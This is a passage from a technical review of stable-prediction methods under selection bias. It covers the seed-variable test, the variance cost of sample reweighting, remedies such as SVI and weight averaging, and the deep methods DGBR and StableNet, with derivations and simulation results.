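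There is one test for each remaining feature, whereas general causal discovery algorithms may need exponentially many. Unrecorded causes don't invalidate the tests, but a predictor that lacks them will be less accurate.

The seed test assumes that causal and non-causal features are independent before selection, and that selection connects them only through $Y$. This assumption fails if the ward depends on the stage of the tumour, or if selection depends on features alone. In the four-cell example from global balancing, $S$ and $V$ agree in 80 of 100 units whatever the outcome. Among the units with $Y=1$, the share with $V=1$ is 0.8 if $S=1$ and 0.2 if $S=0$, so the test would classify $V$ as causal. Independence weights handle that sample correctly but fail on the sample that favours $V=Y$, where the seed test succeeds. An analyst therefore has to know something about the selection before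 choosing between the two methods. Kuang and colleagues suggest transforming the features into independent components first, but leave this to future work.

The test can also miss a cause. The proof relies on a lemma that variables left connected by a causal graph are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but not necessarily in all of them. Suppose $Y=C_0+C_1+\epsilon$, where all three terms are normal with variance 1 and the two causes have a correlation of about 0.618. Conditioning on $Y$ creates a negative dependence that exactly cancels their positive correlation. The test then classifies $C_1$ as non-causal, although it affects $Y$ as much as the seed $C_0$ does. The theorem must also assume that no such cancellation occurs.

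In simulations with 2,000 samples, 30 per cent of the features were causal, and selection depended on how close the outcome was to one non-causal feature. Kuang and colleagues estimated the seed with a method from the balancing literature instead of supplying a known one. Each method in the table ranked the features, and a linear model then used as many of the top ones as there were true causes. An analyst would not normally know that number. The table lists average error and stability error.

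| Features | Lasso | Global balancing | Seed variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 / 0.506 | 0.413 / 0.019 | 0.413 / 0.019 |
| 20 | 1.055 / 0.541 | 1.055 / 0.541 | 0.644 / 0.049 |
| 40 | 1.170 / 0.618 | 1.132 / 0.594 | 0.879 / 0.111 |
| 80 | 1.177 / 0.619 | 1.167 / 0.612 | 1.017 / 0.160 |

The rankings explain why global balancing's error jumped between 10 and 20 features. With 10 features, global balancing ranked the unstable feature fourth, behind the three causes. With 20, it ranked that feature second, so the model used the unstable feature along with five of the six causes. Including this one wrong feature raised the stability error from 0.019 to 0.541. With 80 features, global balancing ranked the unstable feature first, while the seed method ranked it 77th. The comparison favours the seed method because the simulated data satisfy its independence assumption and violate the stability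 assumption behind global balancing. Kuang and colleagues did not run the reverse test, with selection on features alone.

The seed method was also tested on predicting symptom scores from voice recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease. Models were trained on 21 of them and tested on three other groups of seven. The seed method had the lowest error, or close to it, on the new groups, while the lasso and other correlation-based methods did better on the group that supplied the training data. With only seven people in each test group, a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference.

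## The cost in variance, and ways to reduce it

Even when selection depends only on recorded features, so that suitable weights can remove its effect, weighting makes the fitted coefficients more variable, because a weighted sample carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size.

### Why unequal weights raise variance

Take $n$ outcomes whose noise is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, and weights that depend only on the features. The variance of the weighted average outcome due to noise is

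$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_iW_i^2}{\bigl(\sum_iW_i\bigr)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_iW_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_iW_i^2}.$$

An unweighted average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ outcomes would be as precise as the weighted average of all $n$, which is why $n_{\text{eff}}$ is called the effective sample size. If the weights average 1, then $n_{\text{eff}}=n/(1+\operatorname{Var}(W))$. For example, if 90 samples have weight 1 and ten have weight 10, the effective sample size is $190^2/1090\approx33$, and the standard error is 1.7 times that of 100 equally weighted samples.

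The added variance can outweigh the benefit of reweighting. In a simulation from *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, every pair of stable features had a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 training samples, DWR had an average error of 0.600 across the test environments, compared with 0.393 for ordinary least squares, while their stability errors were almost the same (0.054 for DWR and 0.057 for least squares). With 2,000 samples the average errors were 0.464 and 0.388, and with 15,000 they were 0.391 and 0.382. The gap narrows as the sample grows, as one would expect if variance causes most of it.

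### Two correlated normal features

A case with an exact answer shows how quickly the cost rises. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The ideal weights from the theory of DWR, which divide the independent density by the actual one, are

$$w(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\rho^2(x_1^2+x_2^2)-2\rho x_1x_2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

At $\rho=0.4$, a sample at $(2,2)$ has a weight of 0.29, and one at $(2,-2)$ has a weight of 13.2. The second combination is rare when the features are positively correlated, so each such sample has to count for more.

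The weights average 1, so the share of the sample that remains is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. To find $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, one integrates the squared independent density divided by the actual density. This integrand is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12x^\top(2I-\Sigma^{-1})x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The matrix $2I-\Sigma^{-1}$ has the eigenvalues $(1+2\rho)/(1+\rho)$ and $(1-2\rho)/(1-\rho)$. If both are positive, the integral is finite and gives

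$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\to\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If $|\rho|\ge0.5$, one of the eigenvalues is zero or negative, and the weights have infinite variance. The effective size of any finite sample is still positive, but as a fraction of $n$ it falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

The last column of the table shows the variance of a regression slope under these weights, relative to ordinary least squares, when the linear model is correct and the noise has constant variance. The ratio is $(1-\rho^2)^2(1-2\rho^2)/(1-4\rho^2)^{3/2}$.

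| Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the sample kept | Slope variance relative to least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 2.22 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.57 |
| 0.49 | 0.26 | 38.1 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 | infinite |

The variance of the slope estimate increases more than the drop in effective sample size alone would explain, because the largest weights go to samples far from the centre, which already have the most influence on the slope.

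In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen and colleagues describe the weights as a pretreatment that improves the condition of the design matrix, the table of features that enters the regression. Reducing collinearity in this way limits how much a misspecification error can distort the coefficients, but it doesn't protect them from noise in the same way. In a correct linear model with constant noise variance, no weights based on the features give more precise slopes than equal weights.

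The losses multiply as features are added. Ten pairs with a correlation of 0.4, each independent of the others, reduce the effective sample size to $0.714^{10}\approx3.5$ per cent of the actual one, or about 350 for 10,000 records. For normal features, the weights have infinite variance unless every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix exceeds one half. If all pairs of stable features have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so the simulation above was far below this threshold even before biased selection linked the stable features to the unstable ones.

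Three variations show where the infinity comes from.

- **Binary features.** Two binary features that are each 1 half the time keep a share of $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5. In the four-cell example of global balancing, the correlation was 0.6 and the share was 0.64. Binary features have no extreme values, so the weights can't grow without limit.
- **A narrower target.** The features don't have to keep their own distributions. Suppose the weighted features are independent normals with variance $s$ instead of 1. The share kept is then $s\sqrt{(2+2\rho-s)(2-2\rho-s)}/(1-\rho^2)$, which is largest at $s=(3-\sqrt{1+8\rho^2})/2$. At $\rho=0.5$ this gives $s\approx0.63$ and a share of 0.79, and the slope variance is only 1.5 times that of least squares. Even at $\rho=0.9$ the share is 0.35. The regression then describes mainly the centre of the data.
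- **Zero covariance only.** At $\rho=0.5$, one can give a weight of 2.21 to samples in which the two features have opposite signs and 0.40 to the others. This makes the weighted covariance exactly zero and keeps 58 per cent of the sample, but the features remain dependent.

SRDO shuffles each column without narrowing its spread, so it targets the high-variance weights in the table. Building the artificial rows from columns with a narrower spread would target weights with lower variance.

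*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also relaxes the target, but it needs test samples, which are not available under agnostic selection bias. It weights both training and test samples, and its error bounds show a larger effective sample size than ordinary reweighting gives.

### When the sample is too small for exact balance

Too few samples also make the balance imperfect, because a combination of binary features that is missing from the sample gets no weight. Kuang and colleagues (2018) bounded the largest remaining imbalance, $\alpha$, in terms of the number $m$ of missing combinations.

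The worst case is easy to picture when few combinations are missing. Suppose that all $m$ missing combinations have $X_j=1$ and $X_k=0$. Among samples with $X_j=1$, the weighted mean of $X_k$ rises from one half to $2^{p-2}/(2^{p-1}-m)$, while among samples with $X_j=0$ it stays at one half. The difference is the bound given earlier for $m\le2^{p-2}$. If more than a quarter but less than half of the combinations are missing, the bound becomes

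$$\alpha\le1-\frac{2^{p-1}-m}{3\cdot2^{p-2}-m},$$

and once half are missing it is 1, the largest possible value. With ten features, the bound is 0.50 for 256 missing combinations, 0.70 for 400 and 1 for 512 or more.

Even with only 20 features, the bound is 1 for the paper's largest samples, which have 4,000 units. It would drop below 1 only if the sample contained more than 524,288 different combinations of feature values, and some of the simulations have 80 features.

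Kuang and colleagues also average the bound over random samples to get an expected imbalance, which falls with $n$ and rises with $p$. Their calculation treats every way of dividing $n$ samples among the $2^p$ combinations as equally likely. This isn't true of independent draws, because even divisions can arise in many more ways than lopsided ones. For ten features and 4,000 samples, their formula implies about 209 missing combinations and a bound on $\alpha$ of 0.34, whereas independent draws from a uniform distribution leave about 21 missing and give a bound of 0.02. Real features are rarely uniform, however, and may leave many more than 209 combinations missing.

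A second theorem turns imbalance into a bound on the prediction loss. Let $\varepsilon_x$ be the weighted share of combination $x$ minus the share it would have if the features were independent with the same weighted means. With the weights fixed, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$L_P(\hat f)\le L_P(f^*)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2p)}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+2M\sum_x|\varepsilon_x|.$$

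Here $L_P$ is the expected loss, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, $C$ depends on the size of the network and the limits on its parameters, and $M$ is the largest expected loss of any model in the class at any $x$. The last term is the extra loss from imperfect balance, and it shrinks as $n$ grows only if the balance improves.

At the sizes used in the paper, this term makes the bound uninformative. Suppose that each of 20 features has a weighted mean of one half. Under independence, the 4,000 observed combinations would have a total probability of at most 0.4 per cent. In the weighted sample their total probability is 1, so $\sum_x|\varepsilon_x|$ is at least 1.99 and the last term is nearly $4M$, although no model's loss can exceed $M$. Weights that balance every pair of features perfectly would not help, because $\varepsilon_x$ is defined for combinations of all the features.

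The bound has two further limitations. The loss $L_P$ refers to an artificial population in which the features are independent, so even a tight bound would not directly limit the error at a new hospital. The two middle terms also use $n$ rather than the $n_{\text{eff}}$ one would expect for a weighted average, so they omit the increase in variance described above. To address the shortage of samples in practice, Kuang and colleagues compress the features with an autoencoder before balancing them.

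### Penalising large weights

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to penalise the sum of squared weights, as global balancing and DWR already do. The penalty increases the effective sample size but leaves some correlation in place.

The first steps towards equal weights reduce the variance most. In the normal example with $\rho=0.4$, replacing each weight $w$ by the average of $w$ and 1 leaves a weighted correlation of 0.2, half the original, but cuts the variance of the weights by three quarters. The share of the sample kept rises from 71 to 91 per cent. With ten such pairs, each treated this way, it rises from 3.5 to 39 per cent. Capping the weights, as Fröhlich and colleagues do, serves the same purpose.

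Kuang and colleagues varied the penalty in the deep version of global balancing on simulated data with 2,000 samples and 20 features. Average error and stability error both fell as the penalty increased from a low value, then rose when it became too large. The analyst has to find a value between these extremes without data from the test environments.

By design, this remedy doesn't make the features fully independent. The remaining dependence can leave an unstable feature with a nonzero coefficient, and the same penalty applies to a harmful correlation between $S$ and $V$ as to a harmless one between two stable features.

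### Balancing fewer pairs

Much of the added variance comes from removing harmless correlations. For example, a dog's ears and nose usually appear together in photographs, but global balancing and DWR reweight the samples to reduce this correlation too.

The error in $\hat\beta_V$ comes from the links between $V$ and $S$ and between $V$ and the omitted term. Both sources disappear in the limit if the stable features $S$ as a group are independent of the unstable features $V$ as a group, even if features within each group are correlated.

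Making only the groups independent of each other can preserve much more of the sample than making every feature independent. When the features are jointly normal, the loss in effective sample size depends only on correlations between the groups. Suppose five stable features correlate at 0.9 with one another, and one unstable feature correlates at 0.4 with the best linear combination of them. Making the two groups independent leaves an effective sample size of 71 per cent of the original, the same as for a single pair of features correlated at 0.4. Making all six features independent would require weights with infinite variance.

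Because the groups are unknown, *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) estimates them from unlabelled data collected in several environments. The algorithm clusters features by how stable their correlations are across the environments, then learns weights that remove only the correlations between clusters. With ten features in two clusters of five, the weights have to remove 25 pairwise correlations instead of 45. In tests on simulated and real data, the method improved coefficient estimates and made predictions more stable.

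This method no longer fits the agnostic setting, because it needs features, though not outcomes, from several environments. It can also put an unstable feature in the wrong cluster. If every hospital that supplies records assigns wards by tumour stage in the same way, the correlation between ward and stage looks stable, and the weights do not remove it. The error would then appear at a later hospital with a different policy. Leaving the stable features correlated also removes the protection against collinearity, so a small misspecification error may still distort their coefficients.

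*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* proposes SVI, an algorithm that needs data from only one environment. SVI alternates between learning sample weights and selecting a small set of features that predict the outcome. Each step helps the other. Imperfect weights leave some dependence between $S$ and $V$, but if they have made an unstable feature's coefficient small, a constraint on the number of features can still remove that feature. Selection also reduces the need to remove strong correlations among stable features, and removing those correlations inflates the variance.

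*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* compares SVI with the earlier methods. In the simulation with strongly correlated stable features and 1,000 samples, SVI had an average error of 0.376 and a stability error of 0.028. SRDO's errors were 0.405 and 0.034, and DWR did much worse on both measures. SVI's advantage was larger when a random neural network generated the outcome and a smaller network predicted it. With 15,000 samples, the nonlinear version of SVI had an average error of 0.130 and a stability error of 0.002, compared with 0.244 and 0.123 for SRDO.

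SVI is less reliable when the unstable features are also strongly correlated with one another, a case outside its assumptions. With correlations of 0.7 among the stable features and among the unstable ones, 1,000 samples and strong selection bias, its average error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for ordinary least squares. With 2,000 samples, SVI's error fell to 0.458, while the error for least squares stayed at 0.602. SVI also uses the outcome when it learns the weights, and its rounds must run in sequence. If an early round drops a stable feature or keeps an unstable one, later rounds build on that mistake.

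### Choosing a balanced subsample

One can also balance the features by selecting some of the samples and discarding the rest, instead of weighting every sample. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bases the selection on fractional factorial designs. Statisticians use these designs to plan experiments with $d$ two-level factors when testing all $2^d$ combinations is impractical. Each design is a subset of combinations in which the factors, and some of their interactions, are uncorrelated.

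In a design of resolution $R$, all combinations of values occur equally often in any $R-1$ columns. A design of resolution 3 therefore balances every pair of features. Making a feature uncorrelated with every product of $k$ other features requires a resolution of at least $k+2$, because the feature and the product together involve $k+1$ columns. Kuang and colleagues present this control over interactions as the main improvement on global balancing, which balances only pairs. Fitting the model on a small subsample is also faster.

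In the example with $Y=S_1+S_2+S_1S_2$, the four combinations with $V=S_1S_2$ form a design of resolution 3. Every pair of features is balanced, but $V$ is identical to the omitted interaction, so a regression on this subsample gives $V$ a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.6 in the full sample. A design of resolution 4 for three features contains all eight combinations, and a regression on it gives $V$ a coefficient of zero. With four features, eight of the 16 combinations are enough for resolution 4, but the fourth feature then equals the product of the other three, or its negative.

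Subsampling is a doubtful way to reduce variance. It gives all the selected samples equal weight, so none can dominate the fit, but it discards the rest. In the four-cell example, the smallest cells have ten samples, so a balanced subsample has 40, whereas weighting gave an effective sample size of 64. Finding the right samples also gets harder with more features. The standard resolution 4 designs for 20 features have 64 rows. If 4,000 samples were spread evenly over the million combinations, the expected number of rows with a match would be only 0.24. Searching over equivalent designs or accepting near matches can help, but near matches do not guarantee balance.

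### Random weights

In *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw many sets of random weights instead of seeking weights that make the features independent. Each set is a function of the features alone, and they treat each weighted sample as a separate environment. Since such weights leave $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged, the link from $S$ to $Y$ is the same in every environment, while the correlation between $V$ and $Y$ may vary. The training loss includes a penalty, from invariant risk minimisation, when a change in the predictor would improve the fit in one of the simulated environments. The algorithm draws new weights at every training step. The analyst decides how uneven the weights are, so a strong correlation does not force them to become extreme.

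The method works only if random weighting changes the coefficient of $V$ more than the coefficient of $S$. He and colleagues prove this for one feature of each kind under two conditions. The weights must leave the variances and covariance of the features unchanged. In addition, $\mathbb{E}[Vg(S)]$ must vary more across the weighted samples than $\mathbb{E}[Sg(S)]$, where $g$ is the omitted term. For standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the regression equations then give

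$$\operatorname{Var}(\beta_V)-\operatorname{Var}(\beta_S)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Vg(S)])-\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Sg(S)])}{1-\rho^2}.$$

So the second condition is equivalent to the conclusion. It is plausible when selection has made the link between $V$ and $g(S)$ fragile, but it doesn't follow from the definition of stable and unstable features.

The $S_1S_2$ example illustrates the risk. Suppose the weight of each of the eight combinations changes by a small random amount, independently of the others. To first order, each coefficient changes by the sum, over the eight combinations, of the product of the weight change, the combination's probability, its residual and the feature's value. Because every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, the coefficients of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ vary by the same amount, so this variation can't be used to identify $V$ as the unstable feature. Other kinds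 of random weights might do better, but the analyst would have to choose them without knowing which feature is unstable.

The simulations, which use 1,000 training samples and ten test environments and measure mean squared error, are more encouraging. With ten features, random weighting had an average error of 0.423 and a stability error of 0.075. Ordinary training had 0.577 and 0.442, DWR had 0.517 and 0.330, and SRDO did slightly worse than ordinary training. With 20 features, DWR also did worse than ordinary training, with an average error of 0.591 against 0.546, while random weighting had 0.500. He and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of finding good weights in a small sample. With 30 features, random weighting and EIIL, a method that infers environments by splitting the training data, both had average errors of about 0.415.

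### Averaging several sets of weights

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025), the most recent of these remedies, still aims at the original weights. The weight-learning step has many solutions. With more samples than constraints, DWR learns different weights from different random starting values, and so does the neural network in SRDO. The procedure therefore learns ten sets of weights from ten random starts, averages them sample by sample, and fits one predictor with the result. The averaging uses neither outcomes nor environment labels, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

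Averaging several sets of weights reduces their variance. Suppose the weights in each set have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, which halves the effective sample size, and any two sets have a correlation of 0.5. The average of ten sets has a variance of $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$, which raises the effective sample size from 50 to 65 per cent of the full sample. An unlimited number of sets would raise it only to 67 per cent. In the paper's experiments, using more than ten sets also brought little further improvement.

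The average also has to be a valid solution. The paper proves this for a stricter version of DWR, which requires the features' weighted means and covariances to be zero. These conditions are linear in the weights, so if two sets of weights meet them, their average does too. If any solution exists, there are infinitely many when $n>p(p+1)/2+1$. DWR's own penalty includes products of weighted means, so the average of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, the covariance is zero if all the weight is on samples with $(X_1,X_2)=(0,0)$, or if it is all on samples with $(1,1)$, but averaging these two sets of weights makes the features perfectly correlated. The penalty on squared weights makes such extreme solutions unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that averaging keeps the features uncorrelated.

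The proof for SRDO covers a version that estimates the density ratio directly, with a weighting function that is linear in its parameters. It extends to wide neural networks only approximately.

The expected squared error of the averaged weights has three parts: the squared bias of the weight-learning algorithm, its variance divided by the number of sets, and a term that grows with the similarity between sets. Averaging doesn't change the first part. Diverse starting points reduce the third by making the sets less similar. In the experiments, averaging the weights along a single training run did little because those weights were almost the same as the final ones. Averaging the regression coefficients from several runs worked better, but not as well as averaging the weights across runs.

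The table shows average error and stability error in three of the simulated settings. The first two use linear models, and the third uses neural networks.

| Setting | Unweighted | Method | One set of weights | Ten sets averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 within $S$, 1,000 samples | 0.393 / 0.057 | DWR | 0.600 / 0.054 | 0.507 / 0.039 |
| | | SRDO | 0.405 / 0.034 | 0.392 / 0.036 |
| | | SVI | 0.376 / 0.028 | 0.359 / 0.016 |
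| Correlation 0.7 within $S$ and within $V$, 1,000 samples, strong selection | 0.602 / 0.218 | DWR | 0.861 / 0.146 | 0.853 / 0.127 |
| | | SRDO | 0.488 / 0.089 | 0.465 / 0.073 |
| | | SVI | 0.706 / 0.263 | 0.653 / 0.222 |
| Nonlinear outcome, 15,000 samples | 0.221 / 0.080 | SRDO | 0.244 / 0.123 | 0.163 / 0.031 |
| | | Nonlinear SVI | 0.130 / 0.002 | 0.126 / 0.002 |

Averaging sets of weights lowered the mean error in 23 of the 24 comparisons with linear models, though often by little. The published figures contain at least one mistake, since one maximum error (0.353) is below the corresponding mean (0.376). The largest gain was for SRDO in the nonlinear setting, where the network did worse with a single set of weights than with no weights, but clearly better than with no weights when ten sets were averaged.

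But averaging doesn't fix a method whose weights are poor. Even after averaging, DWR had a higher average error than ordinary least squares in the first two settings. All ten sets come from the same training sample, so they share any errors that sample causes, and more random starts can't supply combinations of features that it lacks.

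## Reweighting inside deep networks

Exact balance is not achievable with many features and few samples, and a photograph consists of pixels rather than meaningful features to balance. A neural network can help with both problems by turning the raw input into a shorter list of learned features. Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR), introduced by Kuang and colleagues in 2018, compresses tabular features before balancing them. StableNet, introduced by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, applies sample weights to the features inside an image classifier.

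Deep networks also make reweighting harder because training keeps changing the features that the sample weights have to balance. If a network is large enough to fit every training sample, the sample weights may have little effect on the final model.

### Deep Global Balancing Regression

DGBR starts with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it. The encoder turns the $p$ binary features of a sample into a shorter vector $\phi(x)$, the code. Each of its layers multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The decoder reverses these steps to produce a reconstruction $\hat x$. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the code.

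The balancing loss still treats each original feature in turn as the treatment, but it compares codes instead of raw features. For feature $j$, the algorithm sets that column to zero, encodes the rest, and compares the weighted mean code where $X_j=1$ with the weighted mean code where $X_j=0$:

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{\phi(X_{-j})^\top(W\odot X_j)}{W^\top X_j}-\frac{\phi(X_{-j})^\top(W\odot(1-X_j))}{W^\top(1-X_j)}\right\|_2^2 .$$

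The joint loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\log\bigl(1+\exp((1-2Y_i)\,\phi(x_i)\beta)\bigr)+\lambda_1L_{\text{bal}}+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i^2\,\|x_i-\hat x_i\|_2^2+L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ contains the penalties on weights and coefficients from global balancing, plus a penalty on the squared entries of the network's matrices.

The reconstruction term contains $W_i^2$, so it also penalises large weights, most strongly for samples that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. These are likely to be samples with rare combinations of features, which balancing needs to weight more heavily. This side effect could be stronger than the ordinary penalty on squared weights, since Kuang and colleagues show results for $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 20 but for the ordinary penalty only between 0.0001 and 1.

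Each round of training makes three updates.

1. With the network and the coefficients fixed, gradient descent updates the weights, which the algorithm again writes as squares to keep them from becoming negative.
2. With the weights and the network fixed, a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty updates $\beta$.
3. With the weights and $\beta$ fixed, backpropagation through the whole loss updates the encoder and the decoder.

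The prediction loss still influences the weights, so they can drift towards samples that are easy to fit, as in the shallow method.

Kuang and colleagues estimate that a round takes $O(npd)$ time, where $d$ is the width of the widest hidden layer. Global balancing on the raw features takes time proportional to $np^2$, so with 500 features and a width of 50, compression would cut the time by a factor of ten. This estimate suits an encoder with one layer, because setting one feature to zero changes the layer's input by a single term, which the algorithm can subtract without recomputing the rest. A second layer of width $d$ needs a fresh pass for each of the $p$ features, which takes time proportional to $npd^2$.

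### Does compression make overlap easier?

Kuang and colleagues argue that balancing is easier in fewer dimensions because overlap is more likely to hold and extreme weights are rarer. They rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that, for any $n$ points, some mapping into about $\epsilon^{-2}\log n$ dimensions changes each squared distance between them by at most a fraction $\epsilon$.

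The lemma is little help here. For 4,000 samples and $\epsilon=0.5$, a standard version requires about 400 dimensions, but the simulations have at most 80 features. Preserving distances is also the wrong goal, because it keeps different combinations of features apart, and overlap improves when the code merges them. The probability that $X_j=1$ given the code is an average over all the combinations that share that code, so it can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even if $X_j$ is never 1 for some of them.

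After merging, the weights no longer balance whatever the code leaves out. Suppose $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent fair coins, and $X_1$ is 0 whenever both are 1 and a fair coin otherwise. A code that keeps $X_2$ and drops $X_3$ restores overlap for $X_1$. But after weighting by $X_1$ and the code, the mean of $X_3$ is 0.25 where $X_1=1$ and 0.58 where $X_1=0$. Global balancing on the raw features could remove this difference, because it only has to match the means, which does not require every combination to occur.

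The number of conditions may not fall either. DGBR imposes one for each pair of an original feature and a code dimension. With 20 features and a code of length 10, there are 200 conditions, compared with 190 for pairs of raw features. With 80 features and the same code, there are 800 instead of 3,160, so the number falls only when the code is much shorter than the list of features.

The trained encoder also fits poorly with the lemma. Kuang and colleagues report that its code contains little information about the unstable features, which they attribute to the joint training. If so, samples that differ only in unstable features end up close together, so the encoder doesn't preserve the distances between samples. DGBR then works more like supervised feature selection than neutral compression. That may be an advantage, but it is a different explanation from the one based on overlap.

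### DGBR on simulated data

The simulations used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 training samples with 20, 40 or 80 binary features, 40 per cent of them stable. They covered both 2018 selection designs described earlier, one favouring $V=Y$ and the other preserving the stability assumption. In the first design, the bias rate $r$ is the probability of keeping a unit with $V=Y$, and it was set to 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 for training. The test rates lay on both sides of 0.5, so the correlation between $V$ and $Y$ reversed in some test environments.

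Kuang and colleagues compared four methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the code of an autoencoder, global balancing on the raw features, and DGBR. Global balancing was more stable than plain logistic regression, and DGBR was more stable than logistic regression on the autoencoder's code. DGBR had the lowest and steadiest errors. The rankings were the same in both designs and for all three relations between stable and unstable features.

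The comparison between the two autoencoder methods is the most informative, because both can model interactions but only one balances the features. It suggests that balancing helps beyond what flexibility alone provides. DGBR's lead over global balancing on the raw features is harder to interpret, because the outcome contained products of features that a network can represent but a logistic regression on the raw features omits. DGBR may have gained from a better model of the outcome, from easier balancing, or from both.

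With 2,000 samples and 20 features, increasing the strength of the balancing penalty, $\lambda_1$, at first reduced both the average error and the stability error. Beyond a certain point, the stability error kept falling while the average error slowly rose. Increasing the strength of the reconstruction penalty, $\lambda_2$, kept reducing the average error, but the stability error began to rise once $\lambda_2$ reached about 5.

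### StableNet

DGBR balances learned features against the original features, which must be binary. For photographs, the original features are pixels, and balancing individual pixels would be pointless. StableNet therefore balances the learned features against one another. It also aims to remove nonlinear dependence, which can remain even when covariance is zero.

To measure dependence, StableNet uses random Fourier features, which are cosine functions with random frequencies and shifts:

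$$h(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega x+\varphi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \varphi\sim\text{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

If two variables $A$ and $B$ are independent, every function of $A$ has zero covariance with every function of $B$. The converse needs only cosines: if every cosine of $A$, of any frequency and phase, has zero covariance with every cosine of $B$, then $A$ and $B$ are independent. No algorithm can check them all, so StableNet draws a few at random for each feature, typically five, and adds up the squares of the resulting 25 covariances for each pair of features.

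An earlier example shows how a cosine can reveal dependence that the covariance of the raw variables misses. Let $S$ be $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $V$ be 1 with probability 0.8 when $S$ is not zero and 0.2 when it is. The covariance of $S$ and $V$ is zero, but the covariance of $\cos S$ and $V$ is about $-0.06$. Shifting the cosine by a quarter turn gives a sine, up to sign, which has zero covariance with $V$, so a single randomly drawn function could miss the dependence.

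Training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, the network minimises the weighted classification loss. With the network fixed, the algorithm chooses non-negative weights with an average of 1 to minimise the dependence summed over all pairs of learned features. Unlike DGBR, StableNet does not use the prediction loss to choose the weights, so it does not directly favour samples that are easy to fit. The weights are used only in training, so prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary network. Because the penalty measures dependence only between pairs of features, it could still miss an unstable feature that depends on two stable ones jointly.

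The paper's formula probably contains a mistake. It multiplies both cosines by the sample's weight before taking their covariance, so the weight is squared in their product. Suppose two features with values $+1$ and $-1$ agree in 80 per cent of samples, and use the features themselves in place of the cosines. Weighting the samples where they agree by 0.625 and the rest by 2.5 makes the features independent, but the printed expression then equals $-0.94$ instead of zero. It reaches zero at weights of 0.83 and 1.67, which reduce the correlation only from 0.6 to 0.33. The experiments may well have used the correct weighted covariance.

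Networks train on small batches, which poses another problem. ResNet-18, the standard image network in most of the tests, produces 512 features before its classifier, and these form 130,816 pairs. A single batch contains far too few images to balance so many. StableNet therefore stores $k$ groups of features and weights from earlier batches and adds them to the current batch of size $B$ when it learns new weights. Only the current weights can change. Memory grows with $kB$ instead of the size of the whole dataset. After each batch, every stored group moves towards the current one:

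$$Z_G'=\alpha Z_G+(1-\alpha)Z_L,\qquad w_G'=\alpha w_G+(1-\alpha)w_L,$$

where $Z_L$ and $w_L$ are the features and weights of the current batch and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A large $\alpha$ gives a long memory.

Each of these stored rows blends the features of unrelated images from many batches, so it does not describe an actual image. If the batches are independent and the network changes slowly, a stored feature has $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ times the variance of a real one, about 5 per cent for $\alpha=0.9$. The long memory preserves correlations between features, which can be detected without Fourier features. It tends to weaken nonlinear dependence, because averages of many independent terms are close to jointly normal, and jointly normal variables have no dependence beyond their correlation.

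### StableNet's results in 2021

Zhang and colleagues used four image collections. PACS has seven categories in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). VLCS has five categories from four older photo datasets, and NICO has 19 categories with ten contexts each. MNIST-M places handwritten digits on patches of photographs. In the hardest MNIST-M test, 95 per cent of a digit's training images had backgrounds from the same source, which appeared behind a different digit at test time.

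The table gives accuracy in per cent. The plain network is ResNet-18, except on MNIST-M, where it is a small convolutional network. A ratio of 5:1:1 means that one training environment supplied five times as many images as each of the others.

| Test | Plain network | Best other method | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unseen style, 5:1:1 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| VLCS, unseen dataset, 5:1:1 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
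| NICO, unseen contexts, 5:1:1 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| MNIST-M, 95 per cent dominant background | 66.1 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| PACS, unseen style, similar shares | 79.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| VLCS, unseen dataset, similar shares | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.7 |

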